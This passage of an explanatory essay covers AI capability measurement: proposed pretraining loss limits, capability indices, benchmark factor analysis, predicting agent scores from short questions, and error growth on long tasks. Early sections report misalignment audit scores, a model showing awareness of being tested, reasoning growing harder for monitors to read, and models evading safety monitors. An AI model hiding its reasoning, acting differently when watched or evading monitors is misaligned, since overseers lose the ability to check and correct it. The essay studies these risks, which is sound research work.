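Kaplan describes changes that an ordinary developer might make without intending to cheat. According to 机器之心, they include altering how the learning rate (the size of the training steps) declines at the end of training, training on an objective other than next-token prediction, and letting the format of the test text drift away from that of the training data. Each could raise the measured loss without weakening the model after reinforcement learning. A worse loss costs a company almost nothing because customers are not paying for a low loss. To lower a capability index, the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

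Auditors could catch the cruder methods by reading the training code and data and by training the model further to bring out hidden abilities. Larsen and colleagues suggest both but admit it may be unclear what counts as gaming when a company adopts a new training objective for genuine reasons.

A limit on pretraining would also make reinforcement learning more attractive. Kaplan expects companies to start from smaller, cheaper base models and train them harder afterwards, or even to move ordinary next-token prediction into the later stage. Kaplan argues this could be less safe, because intense optimisation magnifies any flaw in how a task assigns rewards. According to 机器之心, Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has linked some recent alignment incidents to faulty environments.

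As preliminary evidence, Kaplan published an automated audit of four models from the same round of post-training. Lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour.

| Model, from weakest to strongest base model | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The scores improve as the base models get stronger, which fits Kaplan's view that a better base model learns more general lessons from alignment training. However, 机器之心 notes Kaplan's caveat that Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to show awareness of being tested, which may partly explain its better behaviour. Four models from one company are also a small sample. Because all four went through the same round of post-training, the comparison does not directly test the scenario Kaplan fears, in which a company puts a small base model through much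 heavier reinforcement learning.

Stronger pretraining could make models harder to monitor, because a model that can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning gives human and automated monitors less to read. According to 机器之心, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat harder to follow, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. Kaplan acknowledges this risk but expects monitoring models to improve too, and considers a limit on pretraining alone the greater risk. The published scores cannot settle which risk is greater, because they do not measure how well monitors keep up.

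*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) highlights Anthropic's point that companies under a limit could spend the waiting period finding better ways to train. Capability could then jump if someone stole the unused methods or if the companies relaxed the limit. Larsen and colleagues share this concern and would prefer to restrict progress in training methods too. They still favour a limit, because the months gained may be worth a faster rise in capability afterwards and developers could lift the limit gradually.

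### Warning one company, limiting several

Within one company, loss has recently been a good early indicator. The table lists seven Anthropic models from 2026 for which 机器之心 gives both figures.

| Model | Loss on Anthropic's data | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
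| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

In 20 of the 21 possible pairs, the model with the lower loss has the higher score. The exception is the pair in which Opus 5.5 scores above the August internal model. The size of the gain in score tracks the fall in loss much less closely. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, loss fell by 0.002 and the score rose by 4.7 points, while from Fable 5.2 to the November model, loss fell six times as much and the score rose by 6.9 points. Ordering the models by date would also nearly reproduce their order by score, so part of the agreement may reflect Anthropic improving everything at once.

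That record is still useful because the loss is available before reinforcement learning starts. When a base model's loss is well below its predecessor's, the company can expect a stronger final model and arrange extra security, broader testing and more outside evaluators in advance. The company cannot tell from the loss which new abilities to test for. An unchanged loss is not a reason to be less careful, because the scores of the three Sonnet models rose substantially without any change in loss.

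To compare loss across companies, a third party would have to run every company's base models on the same unseen text and adjust for their different tokenizers. Larsen and colleagues think this would be fairly easy, and Ivanov did something similar for models that anyone can download. But even on a shared test, models with equal loss could differ in ability. Differences in training data change how loss relates to task scores even among small base models, and the choice of test text can favour one company's data over another's. Reinforcement learning then adds differences that a test of base models does not measure.

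Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. The method was to predict each model's score on Epoch AI's index from its base model's loss and its release date:

$$\text{score} = a + b \times \text{loss} + c \times \text{date}$$

The coefficient $c$ is the rate at which scores rise among models with the same loss, estimated at 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best downloadable reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year. The first rate is 52% of the second (interval 35% to 75%), which implies that holding loss constant would at most roughly halve the pace of progress.

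The estimate rests on only 19 models, and Ivanov is unsure whether it applies to the leading companies' unreleased methods. It also covers a period when developers were free to improve pretraining. Under a limit, they would probably put more money and staff into reinforcement learning, so progress might slow by less than half. Larsen and colleagues see this as a reason to add other restrictions to a loss limit rather than reject it.

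Loss may still be a better basis for rules than training compute. According to 机器之心, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set a training compute threshold of $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations, but Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used less. Better training methods had let Anthropic improve its models without crossing the threshold. Such methods lower the loss when they improve prediction, but not when they improve only reinforcement learning.

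Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measurements taken after post-training. Faisal lists these as a capability index, checks on whether models can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research. A rule combining loss with the index could have avoided the failure in OpenAI's figures. An agreement to pause at a loss below 0.89 or an index score above 140 would have applied to GPT-4.5, o1 and o3 but not to GPT-4o.

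However, evaluators can measure the index score only once the model exists and its developer can already use it. Anthropic was using its November model internally while that model scored 6.9 points above the company's best released model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that companies wait a set number of days after training such a model before using it for AI research, which would give evaluators time to test it first.

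## From short test questions to success as an agent

The capability index that Kaplan would add to loss draws on many benchmarks made up of short questions, which are far cheaper to run than a trial of the model as an agent. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) reports that running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified costs $1.19 per task, against less than one cent for a graduate-level science question. Each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified requires the agent to repair a real fault in open-source software, and hidden tests check the repair. A model answering a short question has no tools, no feedback and no chance to recover from a mistake, so it is not obvious that its answer would reveal anything about how it would perform on such a task. The main reason to think it might is that models that score higher on one test tend to score higher on very different tests too.

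### A common factor

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) measured this pattern in 4,395 openly available models on 19 sets of puzzles, which range from detecting sarcasm to keeping track of shuffled objects. The average rank correlation between two sets was 0.64. Two sets that both require looking up details in a short list correlated at 0.93, while a test about sports and a logic puzzle about who is lying correlated at 0.11. Earlier studies that Kearns reviews found average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73 on other collections of tests.

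Principal component analysis is the simplest way to summarise such a pattern. The analyst makes a table with one row per model and one column per test, then subtracts each column's average from its entries. A computer finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, with the squares of the weights adding up to one. This sum is the first principal component, and it gives each model a single score. The second component is the weighted sum that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on.

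*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied this method to 77 base models and a set of standard benchmarks covering knowledge, common sense, arithmetic and programming. The first component, roughly a weighted average of all the tests, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together accounted for about 97%. The second component emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third mainly programming.

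A large first component sounds like a discovery, but it mostly restates the correlations. If $p$ tests have equal spread and every pair has the same correlation $r$, the first component's share of the variation is

$$\frac{1+(p-1)\,r}{p}$$

With 19 tests and a correlation of 0.64 between them, the first principal component explains 66% of the variance. Any group of tests that correlate this strongly will produce a dominant component, whatever causes the correlation.

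Psychologists usually prefer factor analysis, which separates what the tests share from what is peculiar to each of them:

$$x = Lf + e$$

Here $x$ is the list of a model's test scores, $f$ lists the model's values on a few unobserved factors, $L$ gives how strongly each test depends on each factor, and $e$ is the part of each score that no factor explains. A confusing answer format can lower a model's score on a test through $e$ without changing the estimate of its abilities. As Kearns points out, principal component analysis has no such term, so quirks of individual tests can affect the components.

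### The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index

Both methods work best when every model has taken every test. In practice, older models took tests that newer ones find trivial, and nobody goes back to run the old models on the new tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, describe the method that Epoch AI uses to join such records together. They give each model one number for capability and each benchmark two numbers, a difficulty and a slope. The expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is then

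$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The curve has the same S-shape as the one that converts loss into accuracy. The formula comes from item-response theory, which examiners developed to compare people who had answered different questions.

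Take two invented models, A with a capability of 150 and B with 140.

| Benchmark | Difficulty | Slope | Model A | Model B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly solved | 100 | 0.1 | 99% | 98% | 1 |
| Easy | 130 | 0.1 | 88% | 73% | 15 |
| Hard | 160 | 0.1 | 27% | 12% | 15 |
| Steep | 145 | 0.3 | 82% | 18% | 64 |

The difference in capability is 10 units in every row, but the difference in score runs from 1 point to 64. The formula can also compare models that have no test in common. Suppose A has taken only the hard benchmark and B only the easy one. B's 73% looks far better than A's 27%, but solving the formula for capability gives

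$$C_m = D_b + \frac{1}{\alpha_b}\ln\frac{\text{score}}{1-\text{score}}$$

which puts A at 150 and B at 140, as it should.

In this example the difficulties and slopes are known. Ho and colleagues had to estimate them along with the capabilities, by finding the numbers that best reproduced the scores of about 200 models on around 40 benchmarks. This works only if enough models have taken both easy and hard tests. The scores also don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. For example, adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty changes no predicted score. Epoch AI sets both by convention, and its current scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

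### Why capability has no natural unit

People often read such an index as they would a thermometer, and conclude from a straight line on the chart that AI is improving at a constant rate. The formula does not support that reading. Let $c = e^{C}$ and $d = e^{D}$. Then the same formula becomes

$$\text{score} = \frac{c^{\alpha}}{c^{\alpha}+d^{\alpha}}$$

This version predicts the same score as the first for every model on every benchmark. But if a line of models gains a constant amount of $C$ each year, its $c$ grows by a constant factor each year. Using an earlier version of the $C$ scale, Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.6 units a year, which is growth of about 82% a year on the second scale. Benchmark results can't show whether progress is really linear or exponential, because both descriptions fit them equally well.

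The spacing also depends on the assumption that every benchmark's S-curve has the same shape, differing only in position and steepness. A real benchmark may instead have many easy questions, a few very hard ones and nothing in between, so that scores rise, stall and rise again. If the analyst allows each benchmark its own shape, the scores still provide a good deal of information about the order of the models but no longer determine the distances between them.

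Benchmark designers write tests that separate the models of their day and drop tests that have become too easy, so the models and the tests change together. The population of AI models is also entirely new every year or two, so it can't provide the partial check that a stable population of human examinees gives on whether this year's exam was harder.

An index can predict agent performance without a natural unit, as long as the relationship between the index and the agent score, whatever its shape, stays the same for the next model. Whether it does depends on why the scores correlate.

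### General intelligence and its rivals

People who do well on one test of mental ability also tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*, for general intelligence. In a 2024 study that Kearns describes, Ilić and Gignac found a similar factor in 591 language models, which they named "Artificial General Ability". It accounted for 65.6% of the variation in test results. If the ability is as general as its name implies, a model with more of it should do better at nearly everything, including work as an agent.

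A population can show a common factor even when no single ability causes it. Schools with large budgets may have better mathematics results, orchestras and swimming teams. These results would correlate across schools, and principal component analysis would find a dominant component, but the common cause would be money rather than a general ability that helps with both swimming and playing the violin. A strong swimming team would therefore not predict a good orchestra at a school that spent its entire budget on the pool.

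For language models, the most obvious counterpart of the school budget is scale. Ruan and colleagues found that within each family of models, such as the different sizes of Llama 2, the first component rose in step with the logarithm of training compute. Kearns tested this explanation by predicting each score from the model's number of parameters and correlating what was left over. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains some of the correlation but leaves most of it. The remainder may still partly reflect scale, because parameter count doesn't measure how much text a model was trained on, and a small model trained for a long time can outperform a larger one.

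Kearns also fitted factor models to the same data. In the simplest, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tests share. When Kearns replaced the straight-line relationship between ability and score with an S-curve and added the size of the AI models as an influence on the factors, the dominant factor split into three, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14%. The S-curve caused the split, since a version with the S-curve but without model size gave almost the same division (41%, 37% and 14%). The split is therefore not good evidence for the thesis's claim that the dominant factor was largely a stand-in for size. Whether the AI models appear to have one general ability or several depends heavily on how the analyst converts scores into a scale.

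Estimated abilities do contain information that model size lacks. Kearns hid each of the 19 tests in turn, estimated the models' abilities from the other 18, and used the lowest 80% of scores on the hidden test to predict the highest 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 with Kearns's factors, 1.47 with principal components, and 3.56 with model size alone. The advantage of factors over components was not statistically significant, so this result does not show that either method is better.

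Shared training data is another possible cause. Most developers train on overlapping collections of web text, so collecting more of it or filtering it better will probably improve many scores at once. Different people also adapted many of the 4,395 models from the same few base models, so the models are far from independent. Ilić and Gignac kept 591 of their initial 3,862 models, partly to remove near-duplicates.

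Developers also focus on improving the same skills. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of progress and found strong evidence of acceleration on three: Epoch's capabilities index, an index of mathematics tests, and the length of task that models can complete. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models on these measures. All three draw mainly on programming and mathematics, which are convenient for reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers. Progress did not accelerate on the fourth measure, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

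If one general ability had begun to rise faster, WeirdML scores should have risen faster too. The comparison is not decisive, because Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, and the tight limits on attempts may have hidden an improvement. Still, the result fits the view that developers were improving models at particular kinds of work. Agreement between the first three measures is therefore weaker evidence of a general speed-up than it would be if they covered unrelated skills.

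None of these findings rules out a broad ability that helps with many tasks, and the explanations can all be partly true. If a general ability explains the old relationship between results on short tests and agent tasks, that relationship should still hold for the next model even if training changes, whereas under the other explanations it should hold only while developers keep dividing their effort in roughly the same way.

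### Early forecasts of agent scores

Ruan and colleagues were among the first to use the common factor to predict how models would perform as agents. They extracted principal components from post-trained models' scores on seven ordinary benchmarks, then fitted an S-curve from the first three components to the score on an agent benchmark. They did this for AgentBench and AgentBoard, which each contain a variety of tasks. To imitate a real forecast, they fitted the curve without the top tenth of models, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 on AgentBoard.

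The curve accurately predicted the scores of the two held-out models, although they were more than 10 points better than any model used to fit it. In the fitted weights, programming questions were important for both benchmarks. General knowledge also mattered for AgentBench, and arithmetic for AgentBoard. The prediction was impressive for 2024, but it was tested on only three scores from two models of the same period, and no developer was then training heavily on agent tasks.

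Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast the performance of future models. They compared six forecasting methods using data on 38 models. Two of the methods predicted benchmark scores directly from training compute or release date. The other four first predicted an overall measure of capability, either the first principal component or an Elo rating, and then converted it into a benchmark score with an S-curve. The Elo ratings, which work like those of chess players, came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. They fitted each method to older models and tested it on the best of the newer ones.

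| Route to the benchmark score | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|
| Release date, then principal component | 8.2 |
| Release date, then Elo rating | 9.5 |
| Compute, then principal component | 10.5 |
| Compute directly | 11.9 |
| Release date directly | 12.5 |
| Compute, then Elo rating | 19.7 |

They chose the second route because Elo ratings were available for almost all leading models. But the test had used ordinary question benchmarks, and some of its forecasts reached only about two months ahead. Applying the method to agents a year later was a considerable extrapolation.

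In February 2025, "Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified for January 2026. It predicted 54% for agents with a simple set-up, consisting of a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor, and 87% for the best set-ups anyone had built. At the time of publication, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks with the simple set-up, while another team's agent solved 62.2% using the same model.

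By January 2026 the best results were a little over 80%. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, scored 80.9%, about 6 points below the forecast for the best agents. The forecast for simple agents was much too low. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had already scored 77.2% in September 2025 with only a command line and a file editor, 23 points above the forecast, although Anthropic let it reason for longer than Pimpale and colleagues' agent could. A likely explanation is that developers had started to train models to use such tools, so the models could do much of what once needed elaborate surrounding software. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that reasoning models might make their forecasts too low.

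The forecast for the best agents missed only narrowly, which is useful evidence that agent progress was roughly predictable over a year. It is weaker evidence that results on short questions can predict success as an agent. The forecast used the date to predict Elo ratings, which are based on users' preferences, and then used those ratings to predict agent performance. Almost any measure that had been rising steadily could have replaced the Elo rating.

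### Two points apart on one test, thirty on another

*APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, October 2025) reported much less encouraging results when it compared models' scores on common tests with their scores on SWE-bench Verified. Six models scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, but their scores on SWE-bench Verified spanned 30 points. Similarly, GLM-4.5 scored below 80 on the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K but solved about as many software tasks as DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2, which scored above 92 on it. Across several common tests and four agent benchmarks, most correlations were weak, and many were negative.

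Part of this is a matter of range. Among people of every age, height and weight are closely related, but among adults within two centimetres of the same height, knowing who is taller says little about who is heavier. If two scores have a correlation of $r$ in a broad population, and a researcher studies a group in which the first score has only a fraction $u$ of its normal spread, the expected correlation in the group is

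$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

With $r = 0.9$ and a fifth of the normal spread, $r'$ is 0.38. In a sample of a dozen models or fewer, a correlation of 0.38 can come out near zero or negative by chance. The weak correlations are therefore compatible with a strong relationship between MMLU and agent performance across all models, good and bad, though that relationship is little help to someone choosing among the six.

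Restricted range is probably only part of the explanation. Under the item-response formula, going from 86% to 88% on MMLU corresponds to a small difference in capability. For the same difference to move a model from 35% to 65% on SWE-bench Verified, the agent benchmark's slope would have to be about seven times as steep as MMLU's. It seems more likely that the six models differed in something MMLU does not measure.

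Differences in post-training may help explain the 30-point gap, because the MMLU scores came from the base models and the SWE-bench scores came from the same models after post-training. Two developers with equally knowledgeable base models can put very different amounts of effort into training them to use tools, read error messages and keep working on a problem. Some of the gap may also come from differences in how the developers ran the tests. Qin and colleagues took the scores from developers' published reports, though they looked for results from the same agent software where possible.

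To fix this, they wrote better short questions. They collected records of successful work by agents and people, and cut them into pieces that a base model can handle. One type of question shows the model the first several steps of a software repair and asks which plan should come next. Another asks for the exact command that a person setting up a program would type next. Others present a report and a web page, and ask which of the report's statements the page supports. The model answers by choosing an option or completing a line, as on an ordinary test.

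Scores on these questions correlated much more strongly with SWE-bench Verified than scores on the common tests did. Some of that agreement may come from shared material, because several types of question use faults from SWE-bench, the larger collection that includes SWE-bench Verified. But scores on the web research questions, which do not use those faults, also correlated strongly. This suggests that the short format is not the main obstacle, since a brief question can still require a decision that an agent has to make.

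The check covers few models and a single agent benchmark, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The scores do distinguish between base models of similar size. Of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, one scored 39 on the software questions and the others scored 23 and 24. Qin and colleagues attribute such gaps mainly to training data, which would fit the earlier finding that data has the largest effect on how loss relates to task scores.

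### How PACE chooses its questions

Song and colleagues took the opposite approach in July 2026. They selected existing questions instead of writing new ones, searching 19 benchmarks for those whose results best predict a given agent score. They had results for 14 models on 44,238 short questions and on four agent benchmarks. These were SWE-bench Verified; GAIA, whose questions require browsing and other tools; SWE-bench Multimodal, where the description of the fault includes images; and SWT-bench, where the agent writes a test that exposes a fault. All the agents ran on the same software, OpenHands.

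The method, PACE, works as follows for one agent benchmark:

1. Set one model aside. The other 13 are the training set, and the aim is to predict the agent score of the one left out.
2. For each short question, calculate the rank correlation between the 13 models' results on it and their agent scores. A strong negative correlation counts as much as a positive one, because a question that better agents get wrong is also informative.
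3. Build a first group from the questions with the strongest correlations.
4. Build a second group by multiplying each correlation by the question's leverage, which measures how much the question contributes to the main patterns in the whole table of results. This favours questions that reflect broad differences between models.
5. Combine the groups into a set of 100 different questions.
6. Compress each group's results into a few components and fit a weighted sum of them to the agent scores. This gives two predictions, $\hat{y}_L$ from the first group and $\hat{y}_G$ from the second.
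7. Average the two predictions, with a weight $\lambda$ chosen for each agent benchmark:

$$\hat{y} = \lambda\,\hat{y}_L + (1-\lambda)\,\hat{y}_G$$

Song and colleagues then repeated the procedure, leaving out each of the other models in turn. When fitting the weights, they also allowed for noise in the agent scores, since a benchmark of a few hundred tasks measures an agent only roughly. They redrew the tasks at random many times, with some appearing twice and others not at all, and fitted the weights to all the resulting averages at once. On SWE-bench Verified, this raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores from 0.39 to 0.67.

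| Agent benchmark | Average error, in points | Rank correlation | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.77 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.09 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.23 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-bench | 5.12 | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | 3.80 | 0.81 | 84% |

The headline error of less than 4 points is an average over the four benchmarks, and the error on two of them was above 5 points. Reaching the same accuracy by running agents on a random sample of the real tasks would cost about 100 times as much. Even with only 25 short questions, the average error was 4.02 points.

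PACE's smallest average error, 2.09 points on SWE-bench Verified, is the least impressive of the four. Song and colleagues compared PACE with the lasso, a standard statistical method that selects questions and fits weights in one step. On this benchmark, the lasso's predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with the real scores, so it could barely tell better agents from worse ones. Its average error was still only 2.82 points, which means the agents' scores must be close together. PACE's error is a modest improvement on that. The ranking results on the other benchmarks are better evidence that the questions carry information about how well models perform as agents.

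### What the chosen questions mean

For SWE-bench Verified, PACE picked 34 questions about web pages shown as images and 29 visual puzzles, although the agent benchmark involves only text. Song and colleagues suggest that these questions best separate leading models, most of which can already handle ordinary programming questions. That may be so, but PACE could also have picked some of them by chance.

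Suppose 6 of the 13 training models answer a certain question correctly, for reasons unrelated to their skill as agents. There are 1,716 ways to choose 6 models from 13. One of these picks out the six best agents, and another the six worst. If all 44,238 questions were like this, about 52 would sort the models perfectly by chance, which is half the number that PACE needs. Some real questions are relevant, and PACE's success on models it had left out shows that its selection is not just luck. But a visual puzzle's place on the list does not show that repairing software requires visual reasoning. Song and colleagues advise against relying on the weights of individual questions.

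The lasso shows how easily a method can learn such chance patterns. Its average error was 0.51 points on the models used to fit it and 5.69 on models not used to fit it. For PACE, the errors were 2.88 and 3.80. Choosing the questions separately from fitting the weights seems to have kept PACE from learning most, but not all, of the chance patterns.

### Why both results can hold

*APTBench* and *PACE* appear to reach opposite conclusions about whether short questions predict agent performance, but they used the questions differently. In *APTBench*, Qin and colleagues tested whether a base model's total score on one test tracked its agent performance after post-training. In *PACE*, Song and colleagues tested finished models, so the answers to short questions could reflect the same post-training that had shaped the agents. They also had agent scores to learn from and could discard the thousands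 of questions that every model answers correctly, whereas an MMLU total gives every question equal weight.

Two models may both answer 87% of the questions correctly but miss very different ones. If the mistakes of the model that is the better agent follow a pattern, PACE can use that pattern. This resembles the weighted loss of Ge and colleagues. In both cases, the low-level results contained the information, but finding it required high-level results for similar models.

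That requirement is also the main weakness of PACE. Of its 14 models, 11 share a developer with at least one other model in the set. For example, the set includes both Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Codex, and both Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5. When PACE predicts the agent score of one of these 11, it usually already uses the score of a close relative that answered the short questions similarly. Leaving out all of one developer's models at once would be a harder test, and closer to evaluating a new company's first model.

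A sample of 14 models also leaves considerable uncertainty. Song and colleagues give no error bars, but a standard approximation puts the 95% interval for a rank correlation of 0.67 at roughly 0.2 to 0.9. The approximation treats the models as independent, so the true uncertainty is larger. The intervals for the other three benchmarks are narrower. However, three of the four benchmarks concern software, and all the results come from a single agent program, so the ranking might change if the models were paired with different tools.

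Developers could also coach a model on the 100 questions, so Song and colleagues propose to keep them secret or replace them regularly.

The safest use of such predictions is to decide what to test next. A company with 20 versions of a model, all trained in much the same way, can use 100 short questions to choose three for a full trial as agents. If the predicted ranking has two of the versions in the wrong order, the company loses a little performance, and the full trial will still measure how well the chosen versions perform.

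Skipping the trial because the predicted score is low is far riskier. Suppose a developer adds a large amount of reinforcement learning on agent tasks, and the model becomes much better at using tools but hardly better at short questions. PACE would keep predicting the old agent score, because the relationship it learned comes from models without that training. Pimpale and colleagues' forecast for simple agents was also too low. Song and colleagues accept that errors may grow when a new model differs from the earlier ones, and recommend adding new models to the training set. But somebody has to run each new model as an agent before adding it, so a new kind of model has to take the agent test before short questions can be used to predict the result.

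## From error per step to success on long tasks

PACE needs data from earlier models to relate short questions to agent tasks. Another argument predicts failure on long tasks directly from errors on single steps. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, presented it in a 2023 debate on a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model writes one token at a time, taking its earlier output as given. LeCun argued that if every step carries even a small chance of a fatal mistake, the chance of avoiding one shrinks with each step, and a long enough output will almost certainly contain one.

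### Multiplying errors

An agent that gets each step right with probability $p$ gets $n$ steps right with probability $p^n$. At 99% per step, it completes 100 steps 37% of the time and 500 steps less than 1% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearranged the formula to find the length of task at which the success rate falls to a chosen level $s$:

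$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Accuracy per step | Success over 100 steps | Length at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 steps |

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% looks like a tiny gain on a short benchmark, but it makes the tasks a model can manage ten times as long. When accuracy is already high, halving the error rate doubles that length. LeCun's arithmetic therefore also supports Sinha and colleagues' more optimistic conclusion that slowing progress on short tests can hide rapid progress on long tasks.

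The same sensitivity makes it risky to extrapolate from a short test. An agent with 99% accuracy will answer all 200 questions on a test correctly about 13% of the time. A perfect score is therefore compatible with 99% accuracy per step, which gives an even chance of completing a 69-step task, and with 99.99% accuracy, which gives the same chance on a 6,931-step task.

The calculation assumes that one error ruins the task, that errors at different steps are independent, and that their rate is constant. The first assumption is reasonable for exact-match scoring of a long answer, but an agent can often recover from an error. If it mistypes a variable name, for example, it can correct the name when the program fails. If an agent makes errors on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine in ten of them, its effective error rate falls to 0.1% and it completes 100 steps about 90% of the time.

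Checking can also do harm. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on the role of human judgement in autonomous AI, notes that models asked to reconsider their answers can spoil correct ones. If $\varepsilon$ is the error rate, $r$ the share of errors the agent repairs and $c$ the share of correct steps it spoils, the effective error rate is

$$\varepsilon(1-r) + (1-\varepsilon)\,c$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 1% and $r$ at 90%, an agent whose checks spoil one correct step in 200 completes 100 steps only 55% of the time. If they spoil one in 100, it succeeds 33% of the time, which is worse than not checking at all. The source of the feedback matters because a failed test gives the agent information it lacked when it made the mistake, while a request to think again does not.

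At the same average error rate, an agent completes more long tasks if its errors cluster in certain tasks than if they are independent. Suppose the average is still 1% per step, but the agent never errs on half the tasks and errs on 2% of steps in the other half. It then completes 57% of 100-step tasks instead of 37%, because more of its errors fall on tasks it would have failed anyway.

### Acting on one's own output

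Whether the error rate stays constant depends on how a mistake affects later steps. Pretraining is a form of imitation learning, in which a system learns to act by copying an expert's recorded behaviour. The recordings cover only situations the expert reached, so a learner that makes a mistake may end up in a situation where it has no example to follow. For instance, a system trained on recordings of careful drivers may never have seen anyone steer back from the edge of the road.

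Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed the worst case in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Suppose that in situations the expert would reach, the learner departs from the expert with probability $\varepsilon$ at each of $T$ steps, and that a bad step costs at most 1. The first mistake can come at any step and may spoil every step from then on, so the expected cost is at most

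$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T-t+1) = \frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2} \le \varepsilon\,T^2$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1%, the sum is about 5 bad steps in a 100-step task and about 20 in a 200-step task, so doubling the length quadruples the number of bad steps.

Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that this growth can disappear. They studied learners that minimise the same kind of loss as in next-token prediction, applied to the expert's actions. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the learner's shortfall after $n$ demonstrations is at most of the order of

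$$\frac{R\,\ln|\Pi|}{n}$$

where $R$ is the most that the total reward for a whole task can vary, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies, or rules for choosing actions, among which the learner has to find the expert's. The length of the task does not appear.

Which of the two results applies depends on how large the penalty for a single mistake can be and whether a longer task requires the learner to learn more. If every bad step is penalised separately, an early mistake in a long task can lead to a very large total penalty. But if only the program working at the end counts, the penalty for one mistake is at most that of failing the task, however long it is. If the same skill is enough for every step, the chance of making a mistake somewhere need not grow with length either, because longer demonstrations contain more practice of that skill. A clerk who has copied ten long ledgers has practised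 addition more than one who has copied ten short ones. If every step needs a different skill, each demonstration gives only one lesson in each skill, and the chance that the learner lacks at least one of them grows with the number of steps.

Recovery also changes the result. If the learner can return to familiar situations within a few steps, total error grows in proportion to the length of the task rather than its square. Imitating an expert who never errs gives the learner little practice at recovering. Reinforcement learning gives it more, because the agent has to continue from situations its own mistakes created.

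### Long tasks with the plan supplied

To test whether the error rate stays constant, Sinha and colleagues removed every difficulty except length. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, a model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no outside knowledge, and the researchers supplied the plan.

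All but the smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were almost perfect on the first turn, even without written reasoning. Yet the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. If its accuracy had been the same on every turn, it would have been at most about 95.5%, well below its accuracy on the first turn, so its accuracy must have fallen during the task.

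The growing length of the record or the errors in it could explain this. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier answers. Very large models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when every earlier answer was correct. Accuracy at that turn fell as the researchers inserted more wrong answers, and larger models were no less susceptible. They call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will tend to follow a record full of mistakes with more mistakes, which is a mild version of the problem that Ross and Bagnell analysed.

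Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce correct results instead of plausible continuations. However, the history omitted their reasoning from earlier turns, and they did not refer back to their earlier answers, which may explain the result just as well. Removing the history also reduced self-conditioning in models that did not reason first.

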